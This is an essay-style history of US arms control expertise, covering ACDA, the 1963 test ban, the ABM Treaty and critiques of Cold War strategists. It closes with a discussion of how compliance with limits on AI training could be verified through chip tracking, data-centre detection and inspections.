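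For most of its history ACDA had only 200 to 300 employees. Congress authorised up to $10 million for it in 1961, but did not say how much should go to each discipline. The Defense Department had far more money for research on detecting nuclear tests alone. Foster told senators in September 1962, in the hearings published as *Arms Control and Disarmament*, that the Pentagon had so far spent about $90 million on this research, called Project Vela. So although most of the subjects in the Act needed social scientists or lawyers, most of the government's money for arms control research went to physicists, seismologists and engineers, and the Pentagon controlled it.

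The agency did support social science. In 1968 the Washington Center of Foreign Policy Research completed a study of how to organise verification. A disclaimer that the study's views were not necessarily ACDA's suggests that the agency had sponsored it. The center examined earlier proposals, including the Rapacki Plan and an American plan to stop making material for bombs, and designed an international arms control organisation. This continued the work Louis Sohn had begun with his courts.

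The agency's work on the test ban in 1962 shows how the disciplines could help each other. In June, ACDA asked the Defense Department what Project Vela had found. Its researchers had lowered the estimated number of suspicious earthquakes and discovered that instruments could detect underground explosions from farther away. A treaty could therefore rely mainly on stations outside the Soviet Union. The diplomats could worry less about whether Soviet citizens ran the stations inside it, or whether an international body could recruit and train enough staff for a very large network. The agency's lawyers then turned the new scheme into a draft treaty.

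But ACDA could not adopt the scheme by itself. It had to persuade the Committee of Principals, where the heads of the relevant departments and agencies settled arms control policy. The committee had grown from five members under Eisenhower to nine by 1962, and Foster was only one of them.

### ACDA's part in the test ban

In the summer of 1962 ACDA drafted two treaties, one banning all nuclear tests and the other banning tests everywhere except underground. The Committee of Principals spent most of its time on the inspections in the complete ban and approved the limited one with little discussion. Foster at first had little interest in a limited ban, but he saw that an alternative would be useful. The Soviet Union rejected both drafts when the United States and Britain presented them in August.

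An exchange of letters in the spring of 1963 revived the talks. In March the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, urged Kennedy to approach Khrushchev again, possibly by sending special envoys. The State Department was suspicious. Llewellyn Thompson, its chief adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Khrushchev was too preoccupied with his quarrel with China, and Kennedy sent Macmillan a discouraging reply.

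Macmillan tried again in April with a draft letter to Khrushchev. Goodby wrote an alternative for ACDA that played down a summit and treated the test ban and the spread of nuclear weapons as separate issues. Kennedy used parts of it when he settled the wording with Macmillan. Rusk then had a reference added to an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, which he thought more likely to succeed than a test ban. Khrushchev agreed in May to receive the envoys, and in July they worked from ACDA's draft of the limited treaty.

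Goodby thinks that without ACDA the decisions would probably have waited for a second Kennedy term. He was defending the work of his own agency, but his account gives at least as much credit to others. The idea of sending envoys came from the British ambassador in Washington, and Goodby agrees that there would have been no treaty in 1963 without Kennedy's personal intervention. The Pentagon's influence is clearest in the treaty's limits. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would not support a ban on all underground tests, and in July each of the chiefs said that even the limited treaty was against the national interest. When their chairman asked for another review of the treaty, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, opposed the review, and Rusk said it was too late for one.

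ACDA's clearest contribution was having a usable text ready. The agency drafted the limited test ban treaty when nobody had much hope for it, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea only on 2 July 1963, less than two weeks before the envoys met.

In late 1962, Foster also twice advised Kennedy to stop testing in the atmosphere without waiting for a treaty. Carl Kaysen, a former member of the Harvard–MIT seminar who now worked at the White House, explored the idea with the AEC and other agencies. Kennedy announced the policy in June 1963. Schelling and Halperin had described this kind of restraint, but the Act's definition of arms control left it out.

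### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

ACDA had a stronger claim to credit for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries eventually promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Some State Department officials wanted a fleet of ships with nuclear missiles that NATO members would operate together. They hoped this would satisfy West Germany without giving it its own bomb. ACDA officials argued that the plan was preventing an agreement with the Soviet Union. In August 1964, Thompson opposed assuring Moscow that the allies would never control the weapons.

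According to Graham, ACDA was almost alone within the government in pressing for the treaty, and then led the American side in the negotiations. The record of State Department opposition supports his account of the dispute over the fleet. But Secretary of State Rusk did not always agree with his department. He had sought an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons in 1963, when Kennedy and ACDA were giving priority to the test ban, and Goodby traces the later treaty partly to Rusk's interest. ACDA could keep pressing for the treaty, but only the president could choose between it and the fleet.

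### Decline and merger

Gerard Smith, who became director in 1969, led the negotiations that produced the first limits on long-range missiles and on missile defences. But Kissinger, now President Nixon's national security adviser, was making private deals with the Soviet government without Smith's knowledge. In 1973 the White House cut ACDA's budget by 30 per cent, and Nixon's spokesman described it as "a research and staffing agency".

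The next director was Fred Iklé, who had asked in 1961 what would happen after a country caught another cheating. Former ACDA officials disagree about him. Graham credits him with restoring the agency's position, while Krepon calls him a reliable sceptic who began to divide the staff by bringing in opponents of arms control. In the early Reagan years, ACDA usually sided with Pentagon officials who wanted to stop agreements. The director's access to the president made ACDA an advocate of arms control only if the president wanted such an advocate.

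ACDA also lost influence because the rest of the government had developed expertise in arms control. Other departments set up their own arms control offices, partly, in Goodby's view, to compete with ACDA. According to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992), expertise was by then spread widely across the executive branch. The State Department's inspector general interviewed hundreds of experts that year and found no agreement on whether the country needed a separate agency.

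John Tierney, who had worked at ACDA from 1981 to 1993, argued in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Tierney, 1995) that an agency should not exist to promote one means of protecting the country over others. He also argued that the Cold War treaties were complete and that other departments could carry them out. The agency spent about $18.2 million of its $61.2 million annual budget on negotiations and $9.6 million on the bureau that dealt with intelligence and verification. Tierney had a point about advocacy, but the Senate had not yet approved the treaty banning chemical weapons, and negotiators were still working on a complete ban on nuclear tests.

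The chemical weapons treaty led to the agency's end. President Clinton needed the Senate's consent by early 1997 if the United States was to help shape the treaty's inspection system from the start. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the treaty and could delay it. He let it go to a vote on condition that the State Department absorb ACDA.

John Holum, the last director, negotiated terms that kept some of the agency's independence. An under secretary of state would attend all National Security Council meetings on arms control and could write to the president through the secretary of state, who had to forward the memorandum but could add comments. The merger took effect on 1 April 1999. In 2005 the State Department combined its arms control and non-proliferation bureaus. By then, according to Graham, nobody in the administration was interested in the under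 secretary's special rights.

Graham argues that an independent agency can recover from years of neglect, as ACDA did in the 1970s, whereas an office within the State Department may disappear for good. But progress in arms control did not closely follow the agency's influence, which weakens his case somewhat. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush concluded major treaties on nuclear and conventional forces even though ACDA had never regained the influence it had in the 1960s.

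### Proposals for a new agency

In 2021 Goodby and Koplow proposed a Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency in *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization*. Koplow, a law professor, had worked on arms control at the Defense Department. Their agency would cover agreements, informal restraint and joint projects such as dismantling old weapons, and would provide expertise on newer problems, including cyber operations and artificial intelligence in weapons.

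They gave three main reasons for creating a new agency. It would show that the country took the subject seriously. Its leader would work on nothing else, whereas the secretaries of state and defense have many other concerns. The agency would also offer specialists a career, since the larger departments keep moving their staff between unrelated jobs. They thought ACDA had succeeded largely because it was small, so ideas reached the director quickly, and because it could borrow scientists from universities for two years at a time.

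Goodby and Koplow left open whether a new agency should also carry out inspections. The 1961 Act allowed ACDA to run control systems, but it never did, and they thought such large and expensive work would have overwhelmed it. They suggested that a new agency might take over some functions of two bigger organisations, the one that maintains American nuclear weapons and the one that sends inspectors to Russia, though it would then no longer be small.

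An agency's size also affects Goodby and Koplow's argument about careers. Goodby wrote in 2017 that career development is a problem in a small agency with a limited mandate, and that hostile officials can capture such an agency, as he believed they had at times captured ACDA. A larger agency could offer better careers, but it would lose some of the speed and concentration that he and Koplow admired.

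Cost is a weaker objection. An opinion article in The Hill pointed out that if the United States bought 599 new missiles instead of the planned 600, the saving would pay for a revived ACDA. Political support is harder to find. Goodby and Koplow thought President Biden might begin by appointing a special assistant, which would not need a new law, but they warned that the right moment for a full agency might then never come. In October 2021, The GW Hatchet, a student newspaper in Washington, reported that Goodby was suggesting a research establishment with scientists and people who understood economics. Kennedy had proposed something similar in March 1960.

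The government has since moved further from having a separate arms control agency. According to the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?*, the second Trump administration planned to merge the State Department's bureau for non-proliferation into its bureau for arms control and deterrence.

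## What the field achieved and whom it served, 1963–2026

ACDA declined, but the study of arms control kept growing. Universities began to train specialists, so people could make a career of a subject that the founders had mostly taken up alongside other work. Later scholars disagree about what the founders accomplished. The political scientist Emanuel Adler credited them with the idea behind the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Wilson argues that they ended up serving the weapons business. The historian Francis Gavin thinks their central concept, stability, conflicted with much of what the United States wanted from its nuclear weapons.

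### The university centres

In the 1970s, foundation money helped the arms controllers create major university centres, as Wilson recounts in *Insiders and outsiders*. Paul Doty, the chemist who had written about smaller powers for *Daedalus*, founded one at Harvard in 1973 with Ford Foundation support. The centre started the journal *International Security* in 1976. Ashton Carter, the physicist who later looked back on the *Daedalus* issue, directed the centre before he went to the Pentagon.

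The centres gave the field the permanent staff that the President's Science Advisory Committee had wanted in 1959, and they also wrote much of the field's history. Adler did his research with money from Doty's centre and thanked Schelling for his comments, so his favourable account came from inside the institutions it describes.

### Adler's case for the experts

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Adler called the arms controllers an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts with shared causal beliefs and policy aims whose knowledge shapes what governments do. He argued that this American community developed the idea of arms control, which the US government adopted as the basis for negotiations and which then spread to the Soviet Union. In his view, this led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

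Members of such a community are supposed to share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy project. The contributors to Daedalus fit this description only loosely. Teller and Schelling, for example, disagreed about whether to stop nuclear tests. Adler answered that the community consisted of several factions with enough in common to oppose rivals such as advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons. This describes the group well, but it makes the theory harder to test, because more outcomes can be attributed to a loosely defined community.

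His evidence that the idea began with these experts is strong. It includes the strategist Colin Gray's judgement that they invented arms control theory between 1958 and 1960. Gray had no reason to flatter them, since he later wrote *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*. The idea also found readers quickly. Brennan's book of the Daedalus essays sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, unprecedented for such a specialised work.

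Adler could point to the advisers who took office under Kennedy, and to what officials said later, as evidence that the government adopted the idea. By 1967 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was warning of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry and explaining how each side's weapons led the other to build more. In 1969 Schelling told Congress that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion both for choosing weapons and for designing an agreement with the Soviet Union. McNamara's change of mind is better evidence than Schelling's testimony, because Schelling was describing his own camp's success, while McNamara ran the department that bought the weapons.

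McNamara was concerned about missile defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States wants 100 warheads to reach Soviet targets after a Soviet first strike that would destroy 40 per cent of its missiles. If each missile carries one warhead, the United States needs about 167 missiles. If the Soviet Union then builds a defence that can stop 60 warheads, the United States needs about 267. The defence has saved nobody, because 100 warheads would still reach their targets, and the Soviet Union now faces 100 more missiles, which may lead it to build more of its own.

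Soviet leaders at first saw no sense in limiting missile defences. In November 1964 they paraded what looked like a missile defence system, which the West called Galosh. At a meeting in New Jersey in June 1967, President Johnson and McNamara pressed the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, to limit such systems. Kosygin replied that defence was moral. Yet on 26 May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that allowed each country only two defended areas, with at most 100 interceptors in each.

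Adler attributed much of this change to meetings between scientists. In early 1964 the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Doty led a Soviet-American group that began meeting the following year and continued for ten years. The argument could have reached Moscow through these meetings, but they do not show that it persuaded anyone there.

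### Other causes of the ABM Treaty

Adler listed several other Soviet motives in a footnote. Soviet leaders believed the Americans had a strong technological lead. They wanted the United States to recognise them as equals and hoped for better relations with the West. They could also use the money at home. And they knew that missiles with several independently aimed warheads were coming, which would make any defence easier to overwhelm. Any of these motives might have led them to sign, whether or not they accepted the theory of stability.

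The cost of missile defence gave both governments a reason to stop building it, and a finance ministry could work this out without help from scholars at Harvard. Suppose a warhead and an interceptor each cost $5 million, and a defender needs two interceptors for each warhead. An attacker can then add 100 warheads for $500 million, and the defender must spend $1 billion to counter them.

Cost explains why a country would give up its own defences, but not why the Americans spent years persuading the Soviet Union to give up Galosh, which few American experts expected to work. Gavin suggests in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that a better strategy might have been to encourage the Soviet Union to keep wasting its money. American negotiators did the opposite, which is some evidence that they took the theory seriously.

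Domestic politics mattered too. The Johnson administration planned to build a missile defence system called Sentinel at 17 sites, and residents near some of them protested. Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would mainly defend missile silos. In August 1969, a Senate amendment to stop Safeguard failed on a tied vote. Since Congress might still block the system, Nixon had good reason to trade it for limits on Soviet weapons.

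The experts had some part in this. They testified before Congress, joined the residents' rallies and used their contacts in the White House, according to Wilson's dissertation. Herman Kahn, who favoured missile defence, complained that about nine in ten of the scientists who usually spoke publicly on defence opposed it. The experts may therefore have done more to bring about the treaty by making missile defence unpopular at home than by persuading anyone in Moscow.

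Nixon and Kissinger are a problem for Adler's account because they decided to conclude the treaty without sharing the beliefs it supposedly embodied. Gavin reports that declassified records show Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the core of the stability argument. Kissinger told a meeting that politics, not the arms race itself, had produced every past crisis.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* offers a way to reconcile these facts by arguing that the treaty's creators and supporters advanced disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. A senator who wanted fewer weapons, one who wanted secure deterrence and one who wanted an edge over the Soviet Union could all vote for it. The influence of Adler's experts explains why the treaty took the unusual form of a limit on defences, but politics and money better explain why both governments signed it when they did. The treaty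 lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences.

### Wilson's case against the advisers

In *Strange Stability* (2025), Wilson denies that the founders simply discovered the logic of nuclear weapons. He had already traced Schelling's idea of stability to Keynesian economics, and now traces deterrence to criminology. Nineteenth-century supporters of deterrence thought fear of punishment would stop rational criminals. Senator Brien McMahon, who had once led the Justice Department's criminal division, brought the term into the nuclear debate in September 1951, when he spoke of spending "sixty billions for deterrence". In 1954 the political scientist William Kaufmann argued that the United States should fit the punishment to the crime by answering a conventional attack with conventional forces.

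The comparison with crime cast the United States as the police and the Soviet Union as a possible offender, though the danger of exposed missiles does not depend on any metaphor. Criminologists had also argued about whether criminals weigh the risks and benefits of what they do, and American officials had much the same argument about Soviet leaders.

The more serious charge, which Wilson made to the Harvard Gazette, is that the advisers represented powerful national security institutions, including very successful weapons contractors, and that these interests shaped their arguments about stability. He said they "always argued for" more research and development to make better weapons, and he calls them "R&D elites".

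The advisers' case against disarmament fits this pattern. Like Schelling and Halperin in 1961, they warned that the first country to rearm would gain a great advantage. Wilson observes in the interview, without trying to refute this argument, that it was very convenient for the organisations the advisers represented, since a disarmed world would have had little use for weapons laboratories.

Some research served both military purposes and arms control. In the 1960s, physicists consulting for the government studied whether lasers could destroy ballistic missiles. According to Wilson's dissertation, their secret calculations and experiments helped found nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in matter. These physicists could examine a weapon that might upset deterrence, advise the government on whether to build it, and gain a research field from the work.

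### Bethe and Garwin on missile defence

In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists who advised the government, argued against missile defence in *Scientific American*. They explained how an attacker could defeat such a defence with cheap decoys. Space has no air to slow a light balloon, so it travels as fast as a heavy warhead. Suppose an attacker sends 10 warheads and 90 balloons that look the same on radar, and the defender has 50 interceptors that never miss. The defender can destroy only half the objects, so on average five warheads get through, and the chance of stopping all ten is less than one in a thousand.

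The article became a model for later scientists who wanted to challenge the government in public. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a review of the book, retells Wilson's finding that Bethe and Garwin had submitted a draft that supported the weapon. The magazine's editors reshaped it through what Wilson calls "assertive hand-holding" until it opposed the weapon. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time, but the activists who later followed their example did not know this.

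The contracts do not make the article wrong. Whether the decoys would work did not depend on who paid the physicist who described them, and the United States closed its only Safeguard site in 1976, a few months after it became fully operational. The story does damage the authors' reputation for independence. Readers who took them for insiders speaking out against the defence industry might have read the article differently if they had known about the contracts and the first draft.

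The case also shows what Wilson means by serving the weapons business. If Bethe and Garwin had simply wanted to please contractors, they would presumably have supported a system that meant large production orders for the industry. Matias reports that Wilson attributes a doctrine of "development without deployment" to such advisers. Under this doctrine, a scientist could oppose building a missile defence but support research on a better one, so the research contracts would continue.

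### A defence of the advisers

Some summaries of Wilson's argument go further than he does. Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability* (2025) describes the scientists as having "a financial incentive to escalate the arms race". Skipped History's interview with Wilson, *Preparing for Peace by Preparing for Nuclear War*, presents arms control as a euphemism for endless weapons development. Wilson was more cautious in the Harvard Gazette, where he said the scientists served forces they claimed to oppose, "sometimes without realizing they were doing it".

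The word "always" is the weakest part of his charge. Bethe wanted to ban all nuclear tests, including underground ones, and this would have stopped an essential part of weapons development. In 1958 Schelling proposed that both countries do without warning systems, which were a large business. Wiesner wanted each side to reduce its deterrent to a few hundred weapons and eventually give it up. A defender of the advisers could fairly say that they lost these arguments and that governments took only the advice that suited the weapons programmes.

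People could also doubt disarmament without having a defence contract. Hedley Bull came to his view by reading the records of the 1930s conferences, and hidden stockpiles were a real problem regardless of who raised it. To show that money shaped the advice, a historian would need to compare advisers who had contracts to similar advisers who did not, or find people whose views changed when their funding did. Bethe and Garwin's article changed in the opposite direction, against a weapon, because of editors who were not paying them to work on it.

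Another explanation for the scientists' power, besides money, is that governments depend on expert forecasts when a weapon is rarely used. Commander Michael Axel makes this argument in a US Naval Institute review that Matias summarises. A general can learn about tanks from past battles, but there has never been a war between two nuclear powers with large arsenals. Physicists and economists therefore gained influence through advice that officials could not easily check against experience, which also made undisclosed contracts more serious.

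Wilson thinks the advisers left the weapons establishment too strong, but other critics, such as Dodge, complain that arms control left the United States too weak. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) credits her with showing that for a century Americans have expected other countries to keep agreements that benefit everyone, and that the results have repeatedly hurt the United States. The two criticisms are partly compatible, because a government can accept bad limits on its forces while spending heavily on research.

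### Gavin and the Berlin memorandum

In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin criticizes the idea of stability itself. He quotes the physicist James Acton, who found that advocates of strategic stability had never agreed on a definition, when they gave one at all. Gavin concedes that the general idea was clear enough, but the United States wanted its nuclear weapons to do more than prevent a first strike.

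Schelling's own work shows the conflict. On 5 July 1961, a few months after *Strategy and Arms Control* appeared, he completed the paper "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", and Kennedy read it on the weekend of 21 July. West Berlin lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany, and Soviet troops and their allies could easily defeat any force the Americans sent to relieve it. Kennedy had to consider what he would do if they destroyed an American division on the road to the city.

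Schelling thought the Soviet Union would not believe an early threat of all-out nuclear war. He also saw little use in firing nuclear weapons to win the local battle, because the fighting would either pause or grow into general war. He recommended that the United States plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". The purpose of a few nuclear explosions, possibly including one on Soviet territory, would be to convince Soviet leaders that the situation might get out of control, and so give them a reason to stop; destroying the targets would be incidental. He expected they might respond with a few nuclear weapons of their own.

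Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, explained the flaw in a 1983 interview. He said that if the Americans used three weapons, the Russians might use six, and the Americans would answer with twelve. At some point someone would decide to stop sending messages and launch a first strike.

Schelling's 1958 model of surprise attack leads to a similar worry. In its basic version, a government is better off waiting as long as it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is below 50 per cent. Suppose an American demonstration raises the Soviet estimate of that chance from 10 to 20 per cent. Soviet leaders would still wait, but they might not be frightened enough to give way over Berlin. If the demonstration raises the estimate to 60 per cent, they would be better off attacking at once. The demonstration works only if it makes war seem more likely, and nobody in Washington could know how much it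 would raise the Soviet estimate.

If both sides have a secure second strike, a demonstration is less likely to start an all-out war, but each side can also take more risks in other disputes. Schelling accepted some danger because he thought a government needs a way to resist pressure without choosing between surrender and general war. That aim is reasonable but hard to combine with a programme for keeping nuclear crises calm.

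Berlin was part of the larger problem of reassuring allies. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, where it expected to be outnumbered, and wanted West Germany to do without its own nuclear weapons. West German leaders would accept this only if they trusted an American president to use nuclear weapons to defend them, even at the risk of American cities. The United States therefore kept looking for an advantage, through more accurate missiles and plans to use nuclear weapons early. Wohlstetter later said that the American strategic force "was not designed to deter an attack on the United States" but to deter or fight a war in Europe.

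So preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which ACDA counted among its main successes, depended partly on forces that made the Soviet deterrent less secure. Gavin argues that a political bargain calmed the dispute over Berlin in 1963. The United States would keep West Germany from getting its own bomb, and the Soviet Union would stop pressing its demands on the city. The United States had a large nuclear advantage at the time. Relations worsened in the later 1970s, after the 1972 treaties had supposedly stabilized the nuclear balance.

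The language of stability could also justify new weapons. During the negotiations that led to those treaties, American officials had described mobile missiles as stabilising because they are hard to destroy. Soviet officials could later cite this when they deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe. That deployment set off a new crisis. After 1972, the United States invested in missiles accurate enough to threaten Soviet missiles in their silos, such as the MX and the Trident D-5.

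Gavin also thinks the early strategists misread history. They feared another Pearl Harbor, but Japan attacked after a long political confrontation that both governments knew might lead to war. They thought mobilisation timetables had dragged Europe into war in 1914, whereas most historians now attribute that war to political decisions. Like Bull, he concludes that governments have to settle their political disputes before limits on weapons can do much good.

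Gavin's historical evidence is less decisive for nuclear weapons. No government before 1945 had to decide within half an hour whether a warning of attack was real, so the rarity of accidental wars before then is weak evidence about the danger of false alarms since. A precaution can also be worthwhile even if the accident is unlikely. Gavin is more convincing when he argues that stability could not be the only aim of American policy, and that strategists who treated it as the only test of a weapon left out the government's reasons for wanting it.

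### Nuclear arms control after New START

The world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 by 2025. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the first large cuts after Gorbachev came to power, and made most of them after the Cold War ended. This supports Bull's and Gavin's views on what makes agreements possible. But to carry out the cuts, governments also needed definitions, counting rules and inspection methods, which the field had spent decades preparing.

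The last of the agreements, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that its expiry in February 2026 left the two countries with no mutual limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. The countries reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a new agreement.

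Before the treaty expired, Russia had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. This was the kind of restraint without a treaty that Schelling had described in 1960. Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. By August, six months after the treaty ended, the newspaper's source said there was no dialogue.

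In July the Russian ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the United States for the treaty's end. Russian state media reported him as saying that Washington had not announced a larger arsenal but had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back into service and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). He was arguing his government's case, but the possibility he described is real, since many missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold.

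Suppose each country has 400 missiles, each carrying one warhead but with room for three. Either country could go from 400 warheads to 1,200 without building another missile. While inspectors can look inside the missiles, each country can be fairly sure the other has not done this. Without inspection, a cautious government may have to assume the other has 1,200 warheads, three times the true number. In the earlier example based on Schelling's Daedalus essay, any estimate above twice the true number was enough to start an arms race.

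At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", since they would need long and meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They agreed to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also said they were committed to "strategic stability", but they announced no limits or other specific steps (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). They set no timetable for the dialogue. Putin said that the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin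 release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

There was one small sign of movement. China has traditionally refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but Xi did not repeat this condition before the meeting. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building its own. He said this would be hard for him, although he also said a country needs only about ten.

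A balance is harder to reach among three nuclear powers than between two. Two countries that each want as many missiles as the other can settle on any equal number. But if three countries each want as many as the other two combined, only zero works. If each has 500 missiles, each wants 1,000, and once they all have 1,000, each wants 2,000. Countries that only want enough missiles to survive an attack can still reach a balance, as in the theory of 1960, but each must now plan for both rivals attacking together.

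Disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan, not a shortage of expertise, caused the present impasse. The United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. China held one meeting on nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023 and declined another because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The specialists of the 1960s and their successors had prepared answers to many of the technical questions, but they could not make governments keep talking during a quarrel about something else. The part of the original programme that needed no agreement has lasted better. All three countries still keep some of their missiles in submarines or on mobile launchers, where an enemy would struggle to destroy them.

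## Does AI governance need a comparable field?

In 1960, natural and social scientists in arms control worked on the same problems and relied on each other's results. Research on AI governance already mixes disciplines in a similar way. Whether it needs anything more depends on how well people now handle problems that no single discipline can solve. In late 2026, people were discussing two such problems: how to check compliance with a limit on AI training, and what such a limit should measure.

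### Who works on AI governance

Several governments employ AI researchers. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Both test advanced models. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written by about a hundred experts, summarises the evidence on what AI can do and what might go wrong. Officials can use it as a handbook, as they could the Daedalus issue. Most of the Daedalus authors argued for their own policies, but the report recommends none.

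Since about 2024, researchers have used the name "technical AI governance" for engineering that helps people make and enforce rules, such as methods for auditing a model or monitoring a data centre. Scholars from other disciplines also work on technical questions. Caputo (2025), at Oxford University's institute for AI governance, warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that legislators in several countries had based new laws on the assumption that AI improves mainly through larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. That assumption might soon be wrong, because companies were already turning to other methods.

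The same institute published the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of one of those methods, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures. In Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord calculated that on long tasks a model may get less than one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, from every million tokens it writes. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and produces.)

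Independent groups do much of the research on how to check compliance with AI agreements. For one such group, the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. They drew on reports from RAND, the Center for a New American Security, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Oxford, and on chip counts by the research group Epoch AI. They also needed a cooling manufacturer's data sheets, a law firm's note on export controls and American statistics on air conditioning in commercial buildings.

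Nine of the ten people who planned the Daedalus issue worked at Harvard or MIT. AI governance research has shifted towards think tanks and small non-profits, many of which depend on a few donors. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has funded work at RAND and Epoch AI, much as the Ford Foundation funded Harvard's arms control centre in the 1970s.

### Checking a limit on AI training

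Developers train an advanced model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A treaty could therefore limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above a fixed limit. The limit ranges from 10^24 operations in the strictest proposal to 10^27, a thousand times as many, in the two most permissive.

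New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

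Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Though only about 5 per cent of the total, a million chips would fill ten data centres of 100,000 chips each.

Inspectors of declared data centres could borrow methods from nuclear safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking building plans for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear plants. Cameras could show whether anyone had moved chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment.

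Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an existing one. Baker and colleagues think a data centre's pattern of power use may reveal which of the two it is doing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also suggest that inspectors re-run part of the work a company has declared and compare the results.

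Random re-runs, like random visits to missile sites, work best against widespread cheating. If inspectors re-run 20 of 1,000 declared pieces of work, they have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one false declaration if 100 are false, but only an 18 per cent chance if 10 are. Re-runs also require a company's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets, so a treaty would need rules on who may see them and what happens if they leak.

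Aaron Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, inspectors would monitor declared chips continuously. If they could not be sufficiently sure that the chips were not doing forbidden work, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and his colleagues compare this rule to the one for American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present.

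The switch-off rule reverses a burden of proof that caused trouble in the nuclear test talks, where an ambiguous seismic signal left the suspected country free to carry on while others argued about an inspection. Under the draft treaty, doubt would count against the owner of the chips, who would have a reason to help engineers find better verification methods. But the rule gives great power to whoever decides how much assurance is enough, and it works only for chips that inspectors know about.

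To find hidden chips, analysts look for the cooling equipment and electricity that a data centre needs. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would be unusual, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones.

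The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each of three proposed limits, assuming each chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | What gives the site away | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large power and cooling needs | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
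| 1,000 | Little; a hospital or hotel may have similar coolers | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

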